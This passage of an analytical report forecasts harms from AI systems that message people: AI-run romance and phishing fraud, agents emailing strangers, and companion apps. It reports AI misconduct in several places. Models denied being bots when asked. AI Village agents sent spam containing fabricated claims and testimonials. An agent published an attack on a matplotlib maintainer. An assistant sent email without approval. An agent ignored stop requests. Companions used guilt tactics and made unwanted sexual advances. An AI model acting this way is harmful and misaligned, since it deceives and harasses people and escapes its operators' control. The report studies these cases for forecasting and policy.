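The study leaves out the stage at which most people would drop out. Participants had agreed to talk every day, whereas a stranger can ignore the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to an investment site, so 46% is not an estimate of the share of people who would lose money. The study does show that an AI system can sustain a friendship for at least a week with people who believe it is human.

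Some participants became suspicious, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this largely to hindsight. It may also mean that people notice the signs but don't act on them until someone gives them a reason to. Asking the partner directly doesn't help. In a separate test, the researchers asked three leading models playing the human persona questions such as "Are you a bot?" The models denied being a bot or avoided the question in all 300 trials.

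### Phishing emails and synthetic voices

Phishing emails try to get the recipient to open a harmful link or give away information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent such emails to 101 volunteers. When an AI system had researched the recipient and written the email by itself, 54% clicked the link. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic phishing emails.

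Those figures are far too high to use as a response rate for strangers. When Reuters tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11% clicked, and those people had also agreed to take part in a study. Someone who clicks still has to enter a password or send money before they lose anything. The more useful result is that AI matched the experts. Fraudsters could already pay an expert to write emails of this quality, but AI makes them cheap enough to use on victims who were not worth that expense.

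Phone calls may change in the same way, because people cannot reliably tell by ear whether a caller is human. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people 16 short openings of scam calls, half in synthetic voices and half read by humans from the same scripts. On average, listeners labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic. They were often fairly confident in their wrong answers.

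A score below 50% does not show that people generally do worse than chance, because the clips came from only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, and a few misleading features could have lowered everyone's score. Listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same pauses and "ums" into both versions. The voices were also generic, so the experiment did not test how well people recognise an imitation of someone they know.

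People who can tell AI from human speech may still miss fraud. All 16 clips were scams, so a listener who correctly decides that a caller is human is no safer. Checking the request itself is more useful, for example by hanging up and ringing the bank on the number on their bank card.

### What still limits fraud

Even if AI makes conversation cheaper, someone still has to receive the payment, pass it on before a bank or the police can stop it, and turn it into something the fraudster can spend. A gang that finds three times as many victims needs to handle three times as many payments. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs reserved the final persuasion for senior staff, who were a small part of the workforce. If AI takes over the earlier conversations, the time these staff have will limit how many victims a gang can defraud, and they would probably choose the richest victims first.

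Cryptocurrency weakens this brake. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency. The FBI says a programme to warn victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024, but people reported losing $7.2 billion to that fraud in 2025 alone. The FTC also takes action against companies that process payments for foreign scammers, partly because suing the scammers is slow and expensive. One payment firm agreed to pay $5 million in 2025.

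Blocking numbers and accounts can work well even when an AI system's conversations cost almost nothing. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that the identity behind a dating or social media profile often cost $70 to $100. Suppose that, in the invented example, a profile costs $80 and the platform closes it after 20 conversations. Each conversation then costs $4.20 instead of 20 cents, and the break-even share rises from 0.02% to 0.42%. The believable opening still makes money, because 0.75% of the people who reply to it pay.

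If the platform closes the profile after 10 conversations, the break-even share rises to 0.82% and the believable opening loses money. The crude opening remains profitable because 5% of those who reply to it pay. Fast blocking can therefore bring back the conditions that Herley described, with fewer victims and more obvious scams. It is less effective against fraudsters who can get new accounts cheaply or who take over real people's accounts.

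Wary recipients still protect themselves, but they take up little of the fraudster's time when an AI system writes the messages. If a person writes them, somebody who asks questions for a week and then refuses to pay has wasted a week of that person's work. An AI system can continue that conversation and thousands of others. This also weakens defensive AI that keeps scammers talking to waste their time, because the tactic only works if the scammer's time is valuable.

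Defensive AI can also check messages for signs of fraud, but general-purpose filters miss slow scams. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters on 250 AI-written conversations for each type of scam. The best filter flagged 98% of tax scams and 76% of online sales scams. None of the filters correctly detected any romance-baiting conversations, though they flagged some for harmless remarks.

Two of those filters look mainly for abusive language, so their failure is unsurprising. The conversations also stopped before anyone asked for money, and until then any one message contained little to detect. The experiment did not test two other defences. A system that follows the whole relationship might detect that a new friend has begun to talk about investments, and a bank can see when a customer who has never bought cryptocurrency suddenly transfers most of her savings to an exchange.

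### How large a rise to forecast

Fraud was growing quickly before capable chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022. Losses reported by older Americans grew by 63% a year, from about $600 million in 2020 to $1.6 billion in 2022. They then grew more slowly, by 23% a year, to $3 billion in 2025. A forecaster therefore cannot attribute the whole increase since 2022 to AI. AI may still have contributed, because growth might have slowed further without it.

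If losses reported to the FTC by people of all ages grow by another 25%, they will reach about $20 billion in 2026. That is a reasonable central forecast, with a judgement-based range of perhaps $17 billion to $25 billion. Part of any increase will reflect an undercount in 2025, when the FTC stopped collecting reports during the government shutdown.

Reported losses could double within a year, but only if fraudsters expanded their capacity to collect money as quickly as their capacity to talk to people. A large rise in attempts is much more likely, because nothing comparable limits the number of conversations. The best early evidence of a change in targeting would be more people reporting small losses, especially in groups that fraudsters used to give up on early. A rise in complaints that mention AI would be weaker evidence, since people may have become more likely to suspect it.

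## Judging the risk of harassment and unwanted messages to strangers

AI agents that write to strangers can do harm even when they aren't trying to steal from them, and most aren't. Many senders may fill a recipient's inbox even if each writes only once. One sender may keep writing after the recipient has refused. Or an agent may attack a particular person, in a message or in public. A forecaster should estimate these harms separately, because nuisance grows with the total number of messages, while a single hostile post can do lasting damage.

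### How harassment is usually defined

Legal definitions of harassment vary, but most combine repetition, distress and the lack of a legitimate purpose. New York's penal law covers repeated acts that alarm or seriously annoy someone, serve no legitimate purpose and are intended to harass, annoy or alarm that person. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions when the target is one person. Causing either alarm or distress can count as harassment, even without intent, if the person responsible ought to have known that the conduct amounted to harassment.

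AI agents fit these definitions badly. Suppose a museum tells an agent to recruit volunteers, and it emails a retired curator eleven times in two weeks from four addresses, although she asked it to stop after the second email. The repeated emails distress her, but recruiting volunteers is a legitimate purpose, and nobody at the museum read the emails or meant to annoy her. A law that requires intent would probably not apply to the museum. The English test is easier to meet, but it depends on what a reasonable person with the same information would have thought, and the museum had little information because it never checked the emails. It is unclear whether a court would accept that as an excuse.

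Repeated contact is also hard to count. If 300 agents each write to the curator once, the messages may come from 300 different operators or from one operator who has contacted her 300 times, and she may have no way to tell which.

For forecasting, it makes more sense to judge harassment by what the recipient experienced and what the operator could have foreseen. On that basis, contact becomes harassment when an operator's agents continue after a refusal or attack someone personally, and a reasonable person would expect this to cause distress. A single polite but unwanted email counts only as a nuisance.

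### Many senders, one message each

A single public comment can now attract emails from more than one AI agent. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay describes leaving one comment about a software product in a discussion with more than a thousand comments. Two agents found it, read the product's website, looked up an email address and sent emails. One offered research on competitors and the other marketing help. Both stated that they were AI, and neither did anything that a harassment law would cover. But if every comment in the discussion drew two emails, agents would send more than 2,000.

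Some people are interested when an agent writes to them unprompted. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, replied to an agent that had emailed him about his recent paper on AI consciousness. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that a Stanford student had given the agent web access and told it to decide for itself what to do. The agent also wrote to researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who did not answer. After Shevlin posted about the email, more agents wrote to him with questions. He expects everyone to receive such messages eventually, and thinks he may need an agent of his own to filter them.

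Sloan, who complained about AI-written promotional email, does not object to cold emails that are either sincerely personal or openly impersonal. The nuisance therefore depends on more than volume. An obvious advertisement may bother a recipient less than a message that fakes personal interest, even if both take the same time to read.

### Contact that continues after a refusal

Debt collection offers older evidence on persistence, because collectors mostly contact people who would rather not hear from them. In a survey that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published in 2017, more than a third of people contacted about a debt said the collector usually tried to reach them at least four times a week. About four in ten had asked a collector or lender to stop, and three quarters of those said the contact continued. More than a quarter of the people contacted said they felt threatened.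 These figures are self-reported, and some of the continued contact was legal, because US law requires collectors to stop only after a written request.

The bureau later set a numerical limit, presuming that a collector who calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt is breaking the rule against harassing calls. An email intrudes less than a phone call, but an agent can send that many emails in little more than a minute. One agent sent the AI Weirdness blogger six within a minute.

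An agent may persist because a refusal never affects what it does next, whereas collectors persist because doing so brings in money. The agent that emailed Shevlin could not read his reply, perhaps because of an error, so a request to stop would have had no effect.

An agent may continue even after it receives a refusal, and strangers have even less control over it than its users do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) examined 695 publicly reported failures of AI agents and chatbots. In 42 of them, somebody recognised the problem but could not regain control. One user repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting her emails, but it continued until she got to her computer and ended the program. Users of the companion app Replika reported sexual advances that continued after they had refused.

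Software faults can also produce a flood of messages without any refusal. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that after a software engineer gave his agent access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts.

### AI Village's emails to charities, journalists and programmers

The AI Village experiment produced two waves of email to strangers, the first in autumn 2025. According to AI Digest, which publishes the project's records, the project told its agents on 20 October to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and on 3 November to create a popular daily puzzle game.

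Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that agents running on four versions of Anthropic's Claude tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Most of the emails contained errors, many of them convenient for the agents' goals. In the poverty campaign, the agents promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and two of its representatives separately declined. One agent then told the others that Heifer had "validated" the tool, and later emails to other people stated that the charity was using it around the world. The puzzle-game emails included made-up testimonials from teachers. The errors were avoidable, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven accurate emails, though it also sent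 far fewer.

On 22 December the project asked its agents to perform as many confirmed random acts of kindness as possible. AI Digest's timeline, which an AI system wrote and which may contain errors, records one agent sending 24 emails on the first day and 31 on the next. The agents verified that each email had been sent, but this did not show whether the recipient appreciated it. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and had one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business.

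Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, received his thank-you email that day. Willison reconstructed the sequence from the project's logs. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address through a public code change and sent a six-paragraph email about six minutes later. The email said that it came from an AI system. Pike responded with a furious social media post attacking both the email and the AI industry's use of resources.

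Two other programmers complained to the agents directly. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, wrote "Stop." Dan Abramov asked the agents to confirm that they had discussed why spamming people is not kind.

| Decision that led to the emails | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Give each agent an email account and a web browser | Project team |
| Keep the same rules after the autumn emails | Project team |
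| Ask for as many acts of kindness as possible | Project team |
| Treat thank-you emails as acts of kindness | Agents |
| Choose well-known programmers | Agents |
| Find addresses that people had not displayed on their profiles | Agents |
| Let emails go out without human review | Project team |

The agents chose the recipients, but the project team's choices allowed and encouraged the emails. Between the two episodes, the agents also became better at reaching people. In autumn, most of their emails did not arrive because they had invented the addresses, but by Christmas they could find real ones. A more capable agent can therefore cause more trouble with the same instructions.

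On 26 December the team told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. When the agents began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, the team banned those too. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told Willison that the team should probably have acted sooner. Willison had at first wondered why the team did not disable the email accounts, but concluded that an agent with an unrestricted browser could register a new account elsewhere.

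Binksmith also thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, and he is probably right. If 300 people spent a minute each on them, that is five hours in total. But Pike objected mostly to other things. Willison argues that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, so he doesn't see the factual errors as the main problem either.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The project requires contributions to come from people. The agent behind the account, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It also replied to the rejection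 with a link to the post.

The rejected code, the post, the link and the account's activity are all on public record. Shambaugh analysed the activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. A person is very unlikely to have done all this by hand. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms from AI, still describes the attack as alleged. The operator's name and the underlying model are not publicly known.

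The operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement on The Shamblog, the operator describes the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the attack drew criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional".

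All of this depends on the operator's account, as does most of the evidence about the agent's instructions, which the operator also released. The instructions describe the agent as a "scientific programming God" and include directions not to back down when it is right, but also not to be an asshole. They don't include any direction to attack anyone. The agent's blog had a copy that matched except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could also post there, so the copy is not independent confirmation.

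Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. The activity record is strong evidence against a person pretending, but much weaker evidence against an instruction from the operator, who could have sent one at any time without leaving a trace on GitHub. A probability above 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack would also be reasonable.

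Shambaugh thinks that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people assume, because either way personal attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace. But the difference matters for forecasting. If the operator ordered the attack, the number of future attacks depends mainly on how many people want to harass someone. If not, it depends on how many agents run with combative instructions, little supervision and somewhere to publish, and it could rise without any increase in malice.

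Even by the operator's own account, the agent's instructions were not neutral. The operator had told it to blog frequently and to handle disputes alone, and kept it running for six days after the attack.

The attack also does not fit well with definitions of harassment that require repeated contact. The agent sent Shambaugh one link, and most of the potential harm came from a public post that employers, or the AI systems they use, might find later. Defamation law, which covers damaging false statements, may be a better fit. Shambaugh limited the damage because he recognised that the author was an AI agent and could spend hours that day writing a response. He had already removed his personal information from the sites of companies that sell it. He expects later targets to be less prepared.

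### An assistant that emailed without asking

A case involving Instinct, a personal assistant made by Spear Street Technology, was much less harmful. In August 2026 the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking first. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), the email was innocuous, but Stanton said it broke her trust, and she disconnected the assistant from her email. The company said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

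The evidence for unauthorised sending is one user's report of one email, and it is not clear that the recipient was a stranger. Some summaries make the case sound larger. *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor, refers to "emails" in the plural. It classifies the case as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible but not documented.

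The case is still relevant because the message went out under Stanton's name. Pike could see that an AI system had written to him, but someone who receives such an email from a person's ordinary account, with no sign that an AI wrote it, may hold the account's owner responsible for words the owner never saw.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

AI Village and MJ Rathbun had open-ended goals and could reach strangers without a person checking the first contact. Instinct could also reach strangers and sent its email without a check, though Stanton's instructions to it are not public. In each case, others besides the person who set up the agent bore the consequences or might have to. Wang and colleagues also found in their wider collection that the people harmed often had no control over the agent or had never used it.

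These cases are nearly useless for estimating how often agents cause trouble. Nobody knows how many agents were contacting strangers over the same period, how many messages they sent, or how many recipients were annoyed but said nothing. Pike, van Rossum and Stanton are well known, and Shambaugh had a blog and the skills to investigate, whereas the same email to an unknown programmer would probably have attracted no attention.

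Incident databases do not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in their titles in two major databases. Of 30 distinct incidents, only six appeared in both, so each database missed many that the other had. Both also depend on public reports, which probably favour severe harms, consumer products and events covered in English. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about how common any type of failure is.

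In AI Village, three known objections to between 157 and 300 thank-you emails give a rough complaint rate of 1–2%. The true share of annoyed recipients was probably higher, since most people delete unwanted email without replying. But famous programmers may object more strongly than most people. A sales pitch or a request for money might also provoke a different response.

### How serious the problem could become

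There is a good case for treating these events as minor embarrassments. The thank-you emails took up a few hours of people's time in total, Stanton's assistant sent one harmless message, and AI Village's agents largely changed course when the team told them to. In a mocking Gizmodo report, Binksmith defended the project as worthwhile because it let people observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. Exposing a problem early in a small experiment may also prevent a larger one.

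The argument that they matter more depends on how many people will run such agents. By late September 2026, Instinct had raised $1 billion and could phone businesses itself, according to Constantin's *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (2026). The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) notes that Claude can also send Gmail messages without approval for each one if the user turns that option on. The entry reports no incidents from the feature, and most of these messages will presumably be ordinary correspondence that the user wants to send.

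Even a low rate of harm can produce many incidents when agents send many messages. Suppose 100,000 people each run an agent that sends ten unsolicited emails a week. Strangers would receive a million emails a week, and if 1–2% led to complaints, there would be 10,000 to 20,000 complaints a week. If one email in a million led to a public attack on the recipient, there would be about 50 attacks a year. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the true rate could be far lower or higher.

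People who use agents to harass others may turn out to cause more hostile contact than agents that nobody directed. Online harassment was already common before such agents existed. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, 41% of American adults said they had experienced online harassment, and 11% said they had experienced sustained harassment. An agent lets a harasser research a target, write many different messages and continue day and night with little effort. This is a reason to expect more harassment from people who already want to do it, but no study has yet measured an increase.

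Nuisance messages will almost certainly increase, because that only requires many operators to each do something that looks harmless to them. It is harder to predict how often agents will keep contacting people who have said no, since a developer can greatly reduce this by making every agent check a shared list of those people. Attacks that no one directed, like the one on Shambaugh, will probably remain rare per agent, but their total is likely to rise as the number of agents grows, and the next target may not have the time or skill to respond.

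## Judging assistants and companions that message their own users first

An assistant or companion has more justification for messaging its own user than an agent has for messaging a stranger, because the user chose the product. But users who grow attached to a companion may find its messages hard to ignore. Whether the messages help depends on how their timing is chosen and for whose benefit. Researchers have measured emotional pressure within companion chats in some detail, but they know much less about the messages that start those chats.

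### How products decide when to write

The simplest products message users on a schedule, such as a weather summary at 7 a.m., or in response to a trigger, such as a bank balance falling below $100. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anticipate and Learn* that even always-on assistants such as OpenClaw and Hermes mostly follow schedules, routines and instructions that their users have set.

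Hu and colleagues built ProAct, a more ambitious system that works between conversations to predict what the user will need. If a user has just scheduled a project review, ProAct may predict that she will want a progress summary. It scores each predicted need by how relevant and timely it is, how much the system still has to find out, and how much the result would add to what it already has. It researches the needs that score well, then sends the result at once, holds it for the next conversation, or stores it silently. It sends the result at once only if the expected benefit justifies the interruption.

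In tests on 200 scenarios with simulated users, ProAct cut the average number of turns needed to finish a task from 8.1 to 6.9. It gave the extra help in replies to messages the simulated users had already sent. The tests show that prediction can save effort within a chat, but they didn't measure whether real people would welcome an unprompted message.

### A rule for interrupting

The rule from Tang and colleagues that compares a message with silence also covers asking a question and carrying out a task. The assistant should speak or act only if it has permission and if:

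expected benefit − cost of interruption > value of staying silent for now

The assistant must have permission for a task, however large the benefit. It must also rule out anything with more than a very small chance of severe harm. If it lacks permission, it may still be able to ask.

Suppose an assistant learns at 10 p.m. that the rail company has cancelled the 7:10 train its user has in her calendar for the next morning. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that she still plans to travel, in which case she would lose 40 minutes if nobody told her. A message now might wake her, which the designer counts as a loss of 2 minutes. A message at 6 a.m., when she gets up, would count as a loss of half a minute and still leave her time to change her plans.

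The assistant could also buy a replacement ticket. That would save her 45 minutes if she travels, but if she doesn't, she would need 30 minutes to arrange a refund. The table compares each choice with never telling her.

| Choice | Value if the chance she travels is 70% | Value if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Message her at 10 p.m. | 26 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Stay silent and message her at 6 a.m. | 27.5 minutes | 35.5 minutes |
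| Buy a ticket | 22.5 minutes | 37.5 minutes |

At the 70% estimate, the assistant should wait until morning. At 90%, buying the ticket has the highest value, but an assistant without permission to spend her money must not buy it. If the only good alternative were a 6:20 train, a message at 6 a.m. might save her only 10 minutes. Waiting would then be worth 6.5 minutes at the 70% estimate, and the assistant should write at 10 p.m.

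An accurate prediction of need is therefore not enough. In the example, the need is the same at 10 p.m. and at 6 a.m., but the best choice depends on how much harm waiting would do. Asking "Are you travelling tomorrow?" would disturb her as much as telling her the news, so the question is useful only if her answer would change what the assistant does.

Estimating the numbers is the hardest part. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant can detect when a user rejects its help, but not whether she would have wanted help when it stayed silent. An assistant trained only on accepted messages will learn to write when people readily say yes, which may not be when they most need help.

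### What companies have released or tested

OpenAI introduced a daily briefing called ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025. It does research overnight, based on the user's past chats and feedback, and presents the results the next morning. Users can also connect their email and calendar. A briefing like this interrupts at most once a day, at a predictable time, so it distracts the user less than the same number of items sent one by one.

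In July 2025, Meta was testing unprompted follow-up messages from the chatbots that people create in its AI Studio. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), citing documents that Business Insider had seen, described the project as a way to bring users back to Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to The Decoder, a bot could write first only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and it could send only one follow-up. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the user must have started the original conversation and that the bot would not write again if the user ignored it. The bots also had to avoid sensitive topics unless the user had raised them.

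These limits would prevent one bot from pestering someone who doesn't answer. But if they apply to each bot separately, a person who has chatted with ten characters could still receive ten messages. Meta is stricter with other companies. Under its *Messenger Platform and IG Messaging API policy*, a business usually has 24 hours to message someone after that person writes to it, or up to seven days if the person came from certain advertisements.

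Companion apps such as Replika also send phone notifications in the companion's voice. Companies rarely publish how many notifications they send or how many users return because of them, so forecasters have little basis for estimating their effect.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companions reply when someone tries to leave. A language model played the user in 200 short chats on each of six popular apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to prolong the chat, such as guilt or a hint of something left to say. The rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used these tactics, so it is possible to build a companion without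 them.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned the companion's reply, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

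| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Extra time in the chat | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
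| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye. The hint produced about 16 times as many messages, but only about 80 more seconds of chat. People stayed out of curiosity after the hint, and some of the other replies angered them into writing back to object, but they didn't stay because they enjoyed it. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where people kept writing after one of these tactics, they said again that they wanted to leave.

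The hint was the most effective tactic, and it caused no detectable backlash. A company that tracks complaints and cancellations would learn to avoid pleading and pretended force, but would have no such reason to avoid the hint. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat, so it does not seem to depend on a long relationship.

All of these results concern replies within a chat. A user who has just said goodbye is still looking at the screen, so a reply is harder to ignore than a notification that arrives three days later. A companion could easily put the same hint into a notification ("There's something I forgot to tell you"), but the experiments did not test that. The 16-fold difference is far too high to use as a forecast for messages that a companion sends first.

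### Complaints about sexual advances

Some Replika users have complained about unwanted sexual messages. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of the app posted between 2017 and 2023. After they excluded very short and very long reviews, 35,105 negative ones remained. They used a language model to search these for complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and people confirmed 800, or about 2% of the negative reviews.

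In 177 of the 800 complaints, users said the behaviour persisted, often after they had objected. In 79, it began early in the conversation, sometimes within the first few messages. Another 93 described romantic or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription. Some users reported advances even after they had set the companion to act as a friend or brother. Many of the other complaints gave too little detail to classify.

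These figures do not measure how many users had such an experience, because people who write reviews are not typical users and the researchers could not see the conversations. But the timing of the complaints suggests that the company's product decisions contributed to the problem and that the company could reduce it. Complaints peaked at just under 3% of monthly reviews around the time in late 2022 when Replika's avatars began sending erotic selfies. They fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features under pressure from Italy's data protection regulator.

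Most of the complaints also concern replies rather than messages that reopened a conversation. The chatbot often introduced the sexual content, but the user was already in the chat. Namvarpour and colleagues did not count notifications separately.

### Minors and dependence

There is little evidence on minors. In the Replika study, 21 of the 800 complaints came from people who said they were minors, but children may be less likely to write reviews or state their age. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children's use of media, 72% said they had used an AI companion at least once. The survey did not measure the effects of messages that companions sent first.

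In the best-known study of dependence, a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to use different versions of a chatbot. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial, and to socialise less. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. If heavy use does cause harm, messages that bring people back would add to that harm, but the trial did not test such messages.

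Monitoring each message for harm is difficult because an affectionate message that is harmless once may be harmful when repeated a hundred times. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting risky behaviours over time instead. One of its eight behaviours is "attachment reinforcement", which includes asking a user to stay or return to meet the model's own emotional needs. Across all eight, the best detector was right about 86% of the time when it flagged a reply, and it found 76% of the cases that a human had labelled. The researchers tested it on replies, but it needs only the text, so a company could also run it on notifications before sending them.

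### What helpful messages can achieve

Trials provide better evidence for the benefits of unprompted messages than for their harms, although most of that evidence comes from messages people wrote in advance. A 2013 Cochrane review by Gurol-Urganci and colleagues found that text reminders raised attendance at medical appointments from about 68% to 79%. These reminders are brief and tied to an event the patient cares about, so they easily justify the interruption.

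Frequent messages can also help when people want support. Free and colleagues (2011) tested the txt2stop programme on 5,800 British smokers willing to try to quit. One group received five supportive texts a day for five weeks, then three a week for six months. The other group received texts unrelated to quitting. Biochemical tests confirmed that 10.7% of the first group had stopped smoking after six months, compared with 4.9% of the second. These smokers had signed up for help with a goal of their own, whereas five texts a day from most senders would be a nuisance.

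The effect of a message can fade as messages accumulate. In a six-week trial, Klasnja and colleagues (2019) gave 44 adults a phone app called HeartSteps that could send up to five suggestions a day to take a short walk or a break from sitting. At each opportunity, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or sent nothing. At the start of the trial, a suggestion raised the number of steps people took in the next half hour by 66%, or about 167 steps. The effect then shrank, and the average increase over the whole trial was 14%, which could be due to chance.

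Randomly withholding messages also solves the measurement problem that Tang and colleagues describe, because the researchers could see what people did when the app sent nothing. Companies that run assistants could likewise withhold a random share of low-stakes messages and compare how users fare with and without them, as well as whether they open the app.

Safety alerts are easier to justify than health prompts because one correct alert can make up for many false ones. If a warning about a gas leak takes two minutes to read and could prevent harm equivalent to 1,000 lost minutes, it is worth sending even when the chance of a leak is only 0.3%. But people learn to ignore alerts when false alarms are frequent, so designers have to account for that too.

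### Why signing up does not settle consent

A user who agrees to notifications on the first day cannot know what the product will send six months later, because the software writes each message later and may use details she had not shared when she agreed. She might welcome a reminder about a dental appointment but not a question about a divorce she once mentioned. The company may also change the product so that weekly messages become daily. Her continued use of the app is weak evidence that she accepts the messages, because she may value the conversations but dislike the notifications.

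Zargham and colleagues note that users typically prefer an assistant to take little initiative at first and more as they get used to it. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, suggest several tools for this. A permission ladder could let a user allow reminders first and personal questions later. An interruption budget would cap the number of messages, so the assistant has to save them for important matters. A "why now" explanation would tell the user what prompted a message, making such messages easier to correct or switch off. The report gives no evidence on how well these tools work.

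Kaur and colleagues also argue that engagement alone is a poor measure of success. Suppose a companion could write "I've been thinking about you" to someone who has not opened the app for three days. There is a 10% chance that she would welcome a chat, which would be worth 10 minutes to her, and the interruption would take 2 minutes of her time. The message has an expected value to her of 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 minute, so the companion should stay silent. If the company adds its own gain to the calculation, the total could become positive and the companion would send the message anyway.

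The company expects a 30% chance that she will reopen the app, since some people return out of curiosity or politeness. If it values a return as much as 5 minutes of her time, it adds 1.5 minutes to the calculation. The total becomes +0.5 minutes, so the companion sends a message that is likely to leave her worse off.

This conflict does not arise with every message. A company that sells subscriptions may lose customers if it annoys them, and a user who returns may be glad that she did. But many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, and longer use increases revenue from all three. An operator may also have other aims, as in the basic income experiment, where the assistant's daily digest steered users towards a topic the researchers had chosen. A message may read the same whether the company sent it for the user's benefit or its own, so a regulator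 would need to see what the company trained or tuned the system to maximise.

### Laws on messages that bring users back

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve American states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. All these laws require companies to remind users that they are talking to an AI and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Few clearly restrict messages that ask users to return.

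Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators of AI companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The first technique it lists is "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". It also lists suggestions that a minor needs to return often, and displays of loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to leave. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms that the enacted law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes the restriction on prompting minors to return.

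The restriction applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. Adults get no equivalent protection from messages that ask them to return. The wording also makes some messages hard to classify. A reminder to take medicine is not a prompt to return for companionship, but a message asking a 16-year-old how her job interview went might be.

Oregon's law is narrower. For minors, the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires reasonable measures against unsolicited messages that feign distress, loneliness or abandonment when a user wants to end a chat, use the companion less or delete an account. That could cover a pleading notification sent after a teenager has said she wants to use the app less, but probably not a cheerful one sent after she hasn't opened it for three days. The law also restricts rewards designed to maximise the time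 a minor spends with the companion.

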